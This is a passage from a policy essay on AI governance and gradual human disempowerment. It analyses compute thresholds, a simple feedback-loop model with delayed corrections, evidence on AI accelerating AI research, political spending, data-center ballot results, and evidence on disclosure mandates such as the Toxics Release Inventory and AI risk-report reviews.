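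California's compute threshold already seems too high to cover many frontier models. In December, less than a year after the law took effect, Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). In a forum discussion that followed, backslashN called this bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since a developer might not need one (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A commenter replied that the statement covers most of Anthropic's models, not all, so the largest and most capable ones may have used more. In that case, Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer in California, but many of its models would not require a report.

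David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has the opposite complaint about a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, which would set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. He warned in October 2026 that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later put leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

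That figure doesn't fit most of Anthropic's recent models, but the two complaints are compatible. Cheaper chips let more small companies afford to cross a fixed compute threshold, while better algorithms make models below it more capable, so the same threshold can become too strict for some developers and too lenient for others. California's revenue test spares small companies the heaviest duties, which answers part of Sacks's objection. The test would be less suitable if a small company could cheaply build something dangerous.

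Legislators could schedule yearly cuts to the compute threshold in the law, but they would have to guess the pace of progress in advance. They could also replace compute with a measure closer to what a model can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, which reflects how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Developers would agree on limits and cross each one only after they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. This would make the threshold part of a balancing loop, because weak monitoring would hold back further progress.

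Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ considerably in what they can do.

Better thresholds would do little about gradual disempowerment, which obedient models can also cause. An insurance company that replaces its claims staff with a small, cheap model doesn't cross a threshold in either law, and neither would a thousand companies that did the same.

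### The case for changing numbers

Meadows' ranking leaves out some practical advantages of numbers, such as how quickly governments can change them. From 2002, Congress let companies deduct an extra 30 percent of the price of new equipment in the first year. It raised this to 50 percent in 2003, and allowed the full price from late 2010 through 2011 and again from 2018. South Korea discouraged automation without creating a new tax, by reducing an existing tax incentive for companies that install robots. The European Union considered a robot tax but did not enact one.

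Frequent changes also let people learn what works. Researchers could estimate the effect of faster deductions because Congress kept changing them and some counties benefited more than others. Nobody could run a similar comparison on a new national goal. Frequently changed policies are also easier to reverse. If a tax turns out to destroy jobs, a legislature can lower it the next year, but rehiring tax inspectors after replacing them with AI would be harder.

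Reversibility also helps a measure's opponents, as the Alaska dividend shows. A company that expects the next government to repeal an automation tax may postpone automating until then. The tax then gives people time, which could be valuable if they use it to build institutions that are harder to undo.

A large enough number can also change how a loop behaves, as a tax of one sixth would in the example of AI-owned capital. But such rates are several times higher than most optimal-tax models recommend, and they would threaten the business of the companies that pay them. A country that imposed such a tax alone would also see investment move abroad. Legislatures can adopt a 3 percent robot tax quickly partly because it would change so little. A tax that could stop the growth of AI capital would probably meet as much resistance as a change in the country's goals.

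## Slowing reinforcing loops or strengthening balancing ones

A tax on AI-owned capital slows a reinforcing loop while it is running, whereas a court that breaks up a monopoly corrects the result afterwards. Meadows thought slowing the loop was usually more powerful, because markets, new technology and other ways of adapting have limits and delays.

Whether this is good advice for AI depends on how late the corrections arrive and whether they weaken as AI makes more of the decisions.

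### A model with one loop of each kind

Let s be the share of important decisions that AI makes, from 0 to 1, and suppose society intends that share to be 0.1. Then

ds/dt = g·s(1 − s) − b(s − 0.1)

The first term is the reinforcing loop. Organizations that use AI do well and others copy them, so AI's share of decisions grows faster as more organizations use it, until few human decisions are left to hand over. The gain, g, sets the speed of this growth. The second term is the balancing loop, in which voters, courts and regulators push the share back toward 0.1 with strength b. Nobody has measured g or b, so the values here are illustrative.

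With g = 0.4 and b = 0.2 a year, s settles near 0.59, almost six times what society intended. Halving g lowers it to 0.32, and so does doubling b, because the final share depends only on the ratio of g to b.

| | g | b | Share settles at | Years to go from 10 to 25 percent | Longest stable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 0.4 | 0.2 | 59 percent | 3.6 | 10.2 years |
| Halve the gain | 0.2 | 0.2 | 32 percent | 11.8 | 6.4 years |
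| Double the correction | 0.4 | 0.4 | 32 percent | 5.9 | 3.2 years |

AI's share follows the same path under both policies, but it moves twice as fast when b is doubled. Doubling b leaves both b and g at 0.4, while halving g leaves both at 0.2.

Speed matters once corrections come late. Suppose voters and courts respond to the share as it was τ years ago. Small disturbances then die out only if τ is less than

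arccos(a/b) / √(b² − a²), where a = g(1 − 2s)

Here s is the share at which the system settles, a is the rate at which a small departure from that share would grow if nobody corrected it, and the angle is in radians. The limit is about 6.4 years if society halves g and 3.2 years if it doubles b.

Five years is a realistic delay. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge ordered remedies in September 2025. If AI's share starts at 10 percent and corrections lag by five years, halving g lets the share climb to about 42 percent, dip to 25 and settle at 32. Doubling b instead lets the share climb to about two thirds by year 9, and the late, strong correction then drives it to zero soon after year 15. In a real society, that would mean reckless adoption followed by something close to a ban.

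Which policy is better here depends on the delay, not on their rank on Meadows' list. If corrections take less than three years, both policies lead to the same share, and a government could reasonably choose the easier one. If they take five, slowing the reinforcing loop works and doubling the correction doesn't. But a government that had already doubled the correction could make its policy work by cutting the delay from five years to three, a level 9 change, which Meadows ranked below both kinds of loop.

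A system can also be stable while humans lose influence. With no new policy, it can remain stable despite a ten-year delay, but only because the reinforcing loop is running out of decisions to shift from humans to AI.

The model leaves out how hard each policy would be to carry out, and halving g might take far more political effort than doubling b. It also keeps g constant, although better AI could raise it. In the model, people can take decisions back as easily as they gave them away. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a survey of AI rules which found that most apply only after companies have deployed a system, when early design choices have already had effects that are hard to reverse.

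### The reinforcing loops already running

In the fastest of the real loops, AI helps researchers build better AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining this loop at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

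METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports these conclusions.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, estimates how much more in three steps:

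1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labor still, perhaps ten times as much.

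Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. The calculation depends on a very simple model of research, but it shows that scarce computing power and harder problems slow this loop by absorbing most of the extra labor. Research will keep accelerating only if AI's help grows faster than the problems get harder. One year at one company isn't enough to tell whether it will, though forecasters have already guessed too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

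In the simple model, better AI would raise g. If g doubled to 0.8 and b stayed at 0.2, AI's share would settle at 78 percent.

Money drives a second loop. AI companies sell access to their models and spend much of the income on computing power, which makes the next models better and easier to sell. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. That rate would multiply revenue by 512 in three years, so it can't last long. Several AI companies also lose money and pay for computing with investors' funds, so a loss of investor confidence could slow this loop faster than any regulator could.

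A third loop turns wealth into political influence. Much of the money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on US elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president is also among its biggest donors. The network supports light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. An earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), says the money is meant to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

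The spending achieved little in the races that drew attention. Two of Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." In a New York primary, the network spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI law. Bores lost, but to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found in late October that only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which campaign-finance observers took as a sign that the industry knew how unpopular it had become.

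AI money also funded a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. The network has significant backing from Anthropic and spent about $15 million supporting Bores.

These results suggest that the political loop is weak when voters are paying attention, but they are a poor measure of its strength elsewhere. Lobbying over the details of a bill attracts much less notice than a Senate race, and a lawmaker in another state may remember what Bores faced. The sums are also small compared with the tens of billions of dollars a year the leading AI companies take in, so they could rise many times over.

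### Whether corrections keep up

Fines under competition law can grow with the companies it polices, but enforcement doesn't speed up in the same way. The European Union, for example, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. The US Federal Trade Commission let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued to undo the purchase in 2020, and lost in 2025 because the judge found that the company by then faced enough competition from apps such as TikTok. Whether or not the judge was right, the case shows that a late correction has to deal with a market that has changed since the problem arose.

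Competition law may also do little to prevent gradual disempowerment. It can stop one company from dominating the AI market, but disempowerment could happen just as well with twenty AI companies. Todd notes that competition from open-source models probably keeps AI's price below its value to users. This limits profits, which slows the loop in which profits pay for more computing power, but cheap AI also encourages more companies to replace people.

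Courts can act faster than they do in antitrust cases. A group of authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for using pirated books, and a year later the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. But the judge had ruled that training AI on books was itself lawful. Courts can't correct most of the steps in a gradual loss of influence, because those steps would be legal.

Unions can respond before a job disappears. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and won a contract that restricts automation. They won because the ports could not run without them, so this balancing loop weakens as machines take over the work. Union membership has also fallen, from roughly a third of American employees in the 1950s to about a tenth now.

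Elections have been the strongest correction so far. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers in 10 states and sided against data centers in 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Voters in Piqua, Ohio, removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a $1 billion Meta data center. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for a moratorium that would last until the state passed new laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. In an NBC News exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

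Elections can also work before anyone votes. Abbott had ordered a halt to data-center permits six weeks earlier, presumably with the election in mind.

The voters weren't all objecting to the loss of human influence. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction among their concerns, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds anger over pollution. Public money was also a concern in Texas, where the state's sales tax exemption for data centers is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Such complaints grow with the number and size of the buildings, so this balancing loop gets stronger as construction speeds up. It wouldn't respond,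 though, if an insurance company replaced its claims staff with software running in another state.

A shortage of data centers could still slow adoption everywhere by making AI more expensive. Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned US capacity. Suppose those states blocked all of it and nobody built elsewhere. If algorithms keep getting six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, developers could do the same work with the remaining 55 percent after about four months. This estimate probably understates the effect of the bans, since developers want both more hardware and better algorithms. But it suggests that one round of local bans would delay developers by months, and that restrictions would have to keep tightening to delay them longer.

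The dockworkers example suggests changing the model so that corrections weaken as AI makes more decisions. If we replace b with b(1 − s), halving g or doubling b no longer holds AI's share at 32 percent. In both cases the share keeps rising toward 100 percent, because each decision that passes to AI now weakens the correction in the same proportion as it slows the reinforcing loop. Starting from 10 percent, AI would make half the important decisions after about 8 years with no new policy, 15 years with b doubled and 29 years with g halved.

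In this version, slowing the reinforcing loop delays the final outcome the most, but prevents it only if the slowing goes further. The share stops short of 100 percent only if b is at least a ninth larger than g, which society could achieve by lowering g or raising b. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether real corrections weaken as they do in this version. Strikes plausibly do, but votes might not, since an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's, at least while governments keep holding fair elections and obeying the results.

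### What each approach would cost

The most direct way to lower the gain of the research loop is to train new models more slowly. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes principles for legislation that would slow everyone, including a speed limit to prevent fully automated AI research, in which AI would improve itself without human involvement. Kaplan gives the same reason for wanting limits.

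Amodei opposes a complete stop because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and a pause would give up great benefits, such as new medical treatments. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, criticizes the plan for slowing development too little. He argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China, so the United States should pause now and try hard to negotiate an international agreement.

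Lifland seems right that slowing down in one country has a limit. A country that slows by itself lowers the loop's gain only at home, and competition pushes it to speed up again once others get close. A delay of a few months is useful for testing one model, but it is short compared with a five-year court case. Slower training also does little about deployment, since companies can keep replacing people with the models they already have.

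A government might slow deployment by letting its agencies automate only a fixed share of benefit decisions each year, or by requiring insurers to keep enough staff to handle claims without AI. Critics would object, with some justification, that people would pay more and wait longer for services that AI could provide cheaply. Slowing deployment is worthwhile only if people use the extra time to build lasting corrections.

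Merger limits are easier to adopt because the laws already exist, and the limits take effect before a company has grown. Opponents argue that many investors fund small companies because they hope to sell them to large ones. The limits are also easy to get around. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and paid it about $650 million, largely to license its technology, without buying the company. Even perfectly enforced limits would have done little to slow OpenAI or Anthropic, which grew mainly by selling their own models and raising money.

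Limits on political spending would weaken the loop between wealth and favorable rules. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that limits on campaign spending violate free speech, and in 2010 it extended that protection to companies' independent spending. Opponents also argue that such limits protect politicians who are already well known. Countries such as Canada and Britain cap campaign spending, so limits are workable, but Americans would first have to change who can rewrite the Court's rule. The 2026 results also weaken the case for making limits a priority, because voters resisted the money without them.

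Adding correction also has drawbacks. Competition authorities could order a company to stop a practice during an investigation. This would shorten the delay, but they would be acting on weaker evidence and would sometimes punish lawful conduct. Stronger unions can protect their members' jobs while harming customers and people looking for work. Local bans may just move a data center to a place with less political power. A ban in a city charter is also hard to adjust if the facts change, which is a mild case of the overcorrection in the model.

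Better measurement is an easier way to shorten the delay, because people can't correct a problem they haven't noticed. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI roughly doubling the pace of progress. In August the company told the public that the speed-up was not yet that large. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in the private version of the same report the company called it plausible that it had already passed a factor of two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this in November, four months after mid-July, and at twice the old pace AI would have made about eight months' worth of progress in that time.

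The delay may also grow. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Amodei's principles, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, address this problem as well as speed. Besides the speed limit, they include outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like that of employees. The two measures suit the research loop better together than separately, because a speed limit is hard to enforce without knowing the speed, and people need time to act on the problems evaluators find. The evaluators' findings would do more to correct the loop if companies had to publish them and someone outside the company had the authority to stop a training run.

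## Changing who knows what: disclosure mandates

A law requiring AI companies to publish outside evaluators' findings would change who knows what, which is level 6 on Meadows' list. She ranked information flows above the strength of feedback loops because new information can create a loop that was missing. For example, a bigger furnace won't keep a house at the right temperature if the heating system has no thermometer.

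A correction works only if people notice a problem, can act on it, and affect whoever caused it by doing so. If any of these is missing, strengthening the others achieves nothing, so supplying missing information can do more than strengthening a feedback loop. But more information won't help people who already know about a problem if they can't act on it, or if their actions don't affect whoever caused it.

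Meadows relied mainly on two examples, an electricity meter and a public register of pollution.

### The meter in the hall

In a suburb near Amsterdam, some houses had their electricity meter in the basement and others had it in the front hall, where the family passed it many times a day. The houses were otherwise alike, and everyone paid the same price for electricity. Meadows wrote in 1999 that families with the meter in the hall used 30 percent less electricity, while *Thinking in Systems* gives the figure as one third.

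Her source was a story she heard at a conference in Denmark in 1973, and nobody seems to have published the measurements. She placed the discovery during the oil embargo, which began in October of that year. If both dates are right, someone compared the houses and she heard about it within about ten weeks.

Researchers have since tested displays that show households how much electricity they are using. ACEEE's *Advanced Metering Initiatives and Residential Feedback Programs* (2010), a review by an American energy-efficiency group, found average savings of 4 to 12 percent from various kinds of feedback. The OECD calls the evidence on displays mixed and doubts the methods of the early trials, which were run by electricity companies and tended to report large savings. Many trials used volunteers, who may have been keen to save anyway. A meta-analysis of 32 American and Canadian studies found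 that displays saved about 4 percent, or 3 percent after adjusting for such problems. *Behavioral, information and monetary interventions to reduce energy consumption in households* (Khanna, Danilenko and colleagues, 2025) looked at information, payments and other measures together and found a small to moderate average effect.

The best estimate for a display is therefore about a tenth of what Meadows reported. Dutch families may have responded more strongly because of the energy crisis, and a display is easier to put away than a meter. Still, a modest price rise could achieve about the same 3 percent saving. If households use 2 percent less electricity when its price rises by 10 percent, a plausible short-run response, a 15 percent rise would save as much as the display. The display may be the better policy, since it costs poor households less, but its effect doesn't show that information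 belongs six levels above prices.

### What the Toxics Release Inventory changed

In 1986 Congress required American manufacturers to report how many pounds of each listed chemical every factory released. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the results each year as the Toxics Release Inventory. Most of the releases were legal. Meadows wrote that emissions had fallen 40 percent by 1990, even though companies faced no fines for them. She gave much of the credit to corporate shame.

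Meadows's figure looks too high for that date. Graham and Miller's *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (2001) puts the fall at 37 percent between 1988 and 1993, and 46 percent by 1999. She may have counted from 1987, the first year of reporting, but researchers widely consider that year's data unreliable.

Two studies suggest that investors helped cause the decline. Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the first figures came out, and that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most then cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Together, these results describe a feedback loop in which disclosure lowers share prices and companies respond by cutting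 emissions.

In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui (2005) found a flaw in the evidence for the first part of this loop. All the companies' figures come out on the same day, so other news that day can move many of their share prices together. If the price of oil drops, thirty oil companies may lose value at once, and a researcher who counts this as thirty independent results will be far too confident. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant effect on the share prices of oil companies. This finding weakens the earlier results but doesn't overturn them, because it covers only one industry.

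Bui also found that refineries had become much cleaner since 1987 without switching to unlisted chemicals. However, their toxic releases rose and fell with ordinary air pollutants, which the law already limited, and refineries that spent more on controlling those pollutants also released fewer toxic chemicals. Refineries were cleaner in states that had set their own goals for reducing toxic releases. Bui concluded that disclosure most likely worked through state and local governments, which used the data to regulate.

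Something similar happened nationally. In 1985 Congressman Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies denounced the figure as paranoid. Their own first reports added up to 2.7 billion pounds, more than thirty times as much. According to Graham and Miller, these reports helped build support for the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which imposed new controls on toxic emissions. So the register's largest effect may have been to change the rules, a level 5 intervention.

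Part of the reported improvement wasn't real. Companies could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and could change how they classified an activity from year to year. One study attributed half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 to such changes. The study covers waste, most of which companies recycled or treated, and it starts after 1990, so we can't use it to work out how much of Meadows' 40 percent was real. New methods sometimes raised the figures too, as when some paper mills' reported methanol emissions went up tenfold.

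The register also counted pounds regardless of how dangerous each chemical was. Executives wanted their companies off the published lists of top polluters quickly, so they often started with cheap changes such as different cleaning procedures. Releases fell by about 7 percent a year until 1993, then by only 2 percent a year for the next five years.

### When disclosure works

The Toxics Release Inventory is an example of targeted transparency, a legal duty to publish specific facts in a standard form so that others can act on them. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, analyzed eighteen such policies and found that they are frequently ineffective or counterproductive. In a later article, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, they describe the cycle that a successful policy has to complete:

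1. An organization publishes facts that people did not have.
2. People see and understand them in time to use them.
3. They change what they buy, where they invest or how they vote.
4. The organization notices and understands why.
5. It responds in a way that serves the policy's aim.

The last step can fail even if all the others succeed. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of nutrition labels, which sometimes had the unintended effect of leading dieters to buy food that was low in fat but high in calories. The paper also argues that new facts have to fit into the existing routines of people and organizations.

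A disclosure policy can apparently meet every condition for success and still do little for health. Los Angeles restaurants have to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, where customers can see it before they sit down. Jin and Leslie (2003) linked the grades to a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that this result did not hold up with better data. A record salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began, and admissions then also fell in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

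The evidence is better for drinking water. American water utilities have to report contaminants to their customers every year, and the larger ones have to mail the report to each customer. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied utilities in Massachusetts and found that the mailing requirement reduced violations of water standards by 30 to 44 percent, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent. Customers can't easily switch to another water company, so the prospect of complaints and political trouble was presumably enough to make the utilities act.

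Reporting of medical errors failed at almost every step. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year, and some hospitals were ten times safer than others. Patients therefore had a strong reason to want the facts, and several states required hospitals to report errors. Fung and colleagues judged these systems ineffective as of 2004. It can take a long investigation to distinguish an error from an unavoidable complication, and often the few people present don't know that an error occurred. Most patients ignored hospital report cards and relied on their doctors, family and friends. Many also had little choice of hospital because of their insurance or where they lived.

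### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think disclosure fails almost everywhere and that better design can't fix it. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), they argue that the people who most need help with a complicated decision are the least able to use complicated information. Simpler forms don't solve this, because each form competes with all the others for the reader's attention. A US agency designed a mortgage form that did well in experiments, but at a real closing the borrower receives it with at least 49 other forms, in a stack that can exceed a hundred pages. Each form a legislature adds uses up some of the borrower's attention, and no single agency has the authority to shrink the stack.

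Another contributor to The Regulatory Review replied that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many situations where disclosure seems to work. The water reports look like one of these. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is convincing about busy people making a rare and complicated purchase, but weaker when officials, journalists or researchers use the facts.

They answer that such experts don't need a mandate to do their work. The pollution register suggests that they sometimes do, since a congressman's best estimate was wrong by a factor of more than thirty before the law forced companies to report. In 1998 the campaign group Environmental Defense used the register to build a website where people could look up polluters by zip code. Almost immediately, the head of the chemical industry's association warned its members that they would have to cut emissions further. The site cost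 about $450,000, which would not have been enough to measure emissions at some 20,000 factories.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also point out that companies would rather disclose than face other kinds of regulation. This is a danger for AI policy, because a legislature could pass a disclosure law and treat the problem as solved.

### Who would act on AI disclosures

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both cover developers of the most powerful AI models, and the European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a bill in November 2025 that would require large companies and federal agencies to report quarterly on AI's effects on jobs.

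| Disclosure | Who receives it | What they could do | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and reports on new models (California, New York) | Everyone | The state can sue a company that breaks its own framework; researchers can compare companies | Companies write their own frameworks and can redact what they publish |
| Safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | State officials | Investigate, warn others, propose new rules | The company first has to notice the incident and decide that it qualifies |
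| Technical documentation and serious incidents (EU) | Mainly the European Commission | Demand changes, restrict the model or fine the company | The public sees little, so the result depends on the Commission's expertise and will |
| Summary of training data (EU) | Everyone | Copyright holders can complain or sue | The summary may be too general to identify a particular work |
| Jobs lost, created or left unfilled because of AI (US proposal) | Labor Department, then everyone | Unions can bargain; legislators can change taxes or training | Employers decide whether AI was the cause |

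Few members of the public will read a safety framework, so the California and New York laws depend on officials and experts. This could work, as it apparently did with state regulation of toxic chemicals. But California's fines are at most $1 million per violation, which a company with $30 billion in yearly revenue takes in every 18 minutes. The law's protection for employees who report serious dangers may matter more, because employees can tell whether their company follows its framework.

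The European system has a shorter path from information to action, because the Commission receives the facts and can act on them without waiting for customers or voters. But it also faces less outside pressure to act, since outsiders can't see most of what it knows.

These laws focus on disasters. California, for instance, defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An insurance company that replaced its claims staff with AI would have nothing to report under any of these laws. The job-reporting proposal comes closest to measuring gradual disempowerment.

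New York has tried a simple version. In March 2025 the state added a checkbox to the form that employers file before large layoffs, asking whether technological innovation or automation was a cause. By early 2026 about 160 companies had filed the form, and none had ticked the box. There is no way to tell from the form whether AI had caused none of these layoffs or companies didn't want to admit that it had.

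Even an honest employer may not know how many job losses AI caused. Suppose a bank adopts AI, loses business in a recession and cuts 500 jobs. Some of those jobs would have gone anyway, and nobody can say exactly how many. Employers may also change their answer depending on who is asking, since blaming AI can make a company look efficient to investors but callous to others. A better rule would require employers to report facts that don't depend on a judgment about causes, such as the number of employees in each occupation and spending on AI. Researchers could then compare companies that adopted AI early with similar ones that did not. The employee counts would also reflect jobs that companies stopped filling, which layoff notices miss.

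### What METR could see and the public could not

Anthropic removes some passages from its risk reports before publishing them, but lets METR see more. In March 2026, METR (2026) used an unredacted copy to review the company's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also draws on evidence from the previous review: a copy of the report that includes five passages Anthropic left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

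METR published two versions of each review because Anthropic was changing its reports. Some of those changes were probably responses to METR. If so, one expert reader completed the cycle that Weil and colleagues describe, without help from the public.

A trusted reviewer can also tell other readers whether the missing passages matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This statement is useful to the public and still protects the companies' secrets. But METR gave much less reassurance about its autumn estimate of research acceleration, because Anthropic had redacted so much of the evidence.

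So outsiders can learn a reviewer's conclusion and roughly how much to trust it, but they often can't check the reasoning. They also depend on the company to give the reviewer access. California requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but doesn't require them to use any. A reviewer who needs the company's permission to return may hesitate to publish harsh findings, though METR has criticized Anthropic openly. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, had the power to request an outside review and had not used it.

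Risk reports also go out of date quickly. The August report covered events only up to July 15. The pollution figures were more than a year old when they came out but were still useful because factories change slowly. A year-old report on an AI company might describe models that hardly anyone uses anymore.

### Measuring human influence

Someone has to decide how to measure human influence before a law can require companies to report it. Kulveit and colleagues point to two existing statistics. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), and payments for labor about 60 percent, so the economy still mostly consists of people producing things for other people. They warn that GDP could keep growing even as people lose control of what the economy produces.

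Neither statistic is a reliable warning of disempowerment. People could keep spending government payments long after they had lost their say in how the government is run. By one official measure, labor's share of income in American business fell from about 64 percent around 2000 to about 57 percent a decade later, before AI could do much office work. Anyone relying on labor's share would have raised the alarm too early.

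Kulveit and colleagues also propose new measures, including AI's share of GDP. This share can fall even as AI does more work, because it depends on AI's price. If an insurer that pays its claims staff $10 million a year replaces them with AI that costs $1 million, the AI company's sales rise by $1 million, and the other $9 million becomes profit for the insurer or lower premiums. If the price of AI then halves, AI's measured share of GDP halves too, although AI still does all the claims work. Statisticians could instead value AI's work at the wages people would have been paid to do it, but this would overstate AI's share when it does things nobody would have paid a person to do, such as summarizing every email.

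Another proposal is to track the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A simple count would be misleading, because a trading program makes millions of small decisions while a merger is a single large one. It is also hard to say who made a decision. If a manager approves 200 AI recommendations a day, company records will show 200 human decisions, whether the manager considered each one carefully or none of them.

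How often people overrule the AI doesn't settle the question either, since they would rarely overrule a system that was nearly always right. A more informative test would be to slip deliberately wrong recommendations into the manager's normal work and count how many the manager catches. Inspectors already test airport security this way. In 2015, undercover investigators got fake weapons and explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

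Such a test measures whether people can still correct an AI system, which is only one part of human influence. It doesn't measure whether they chose the system's goals, and companies could coach their staff to pass. Weil and colleagues advise against mandatory disclosure when there is no agreed measure, so it would make sense to develop one before writing it into law. Insurance regulators, who already inspect claims files, could run the first trials. National surveys can also help, but small changes in wording can change the results. When the US Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they used AI in any part of their work, instead of only in producing goods or services, the share reporting AI use rose from about a tenth to about a sixth.

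Disclosure is worth requiring before the measures are perfect, because once an insurer has let its experienced claims staff go, nobody can find out how many of the AI's mistakes those staff would have caught.

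## Changing rules and the power to write them

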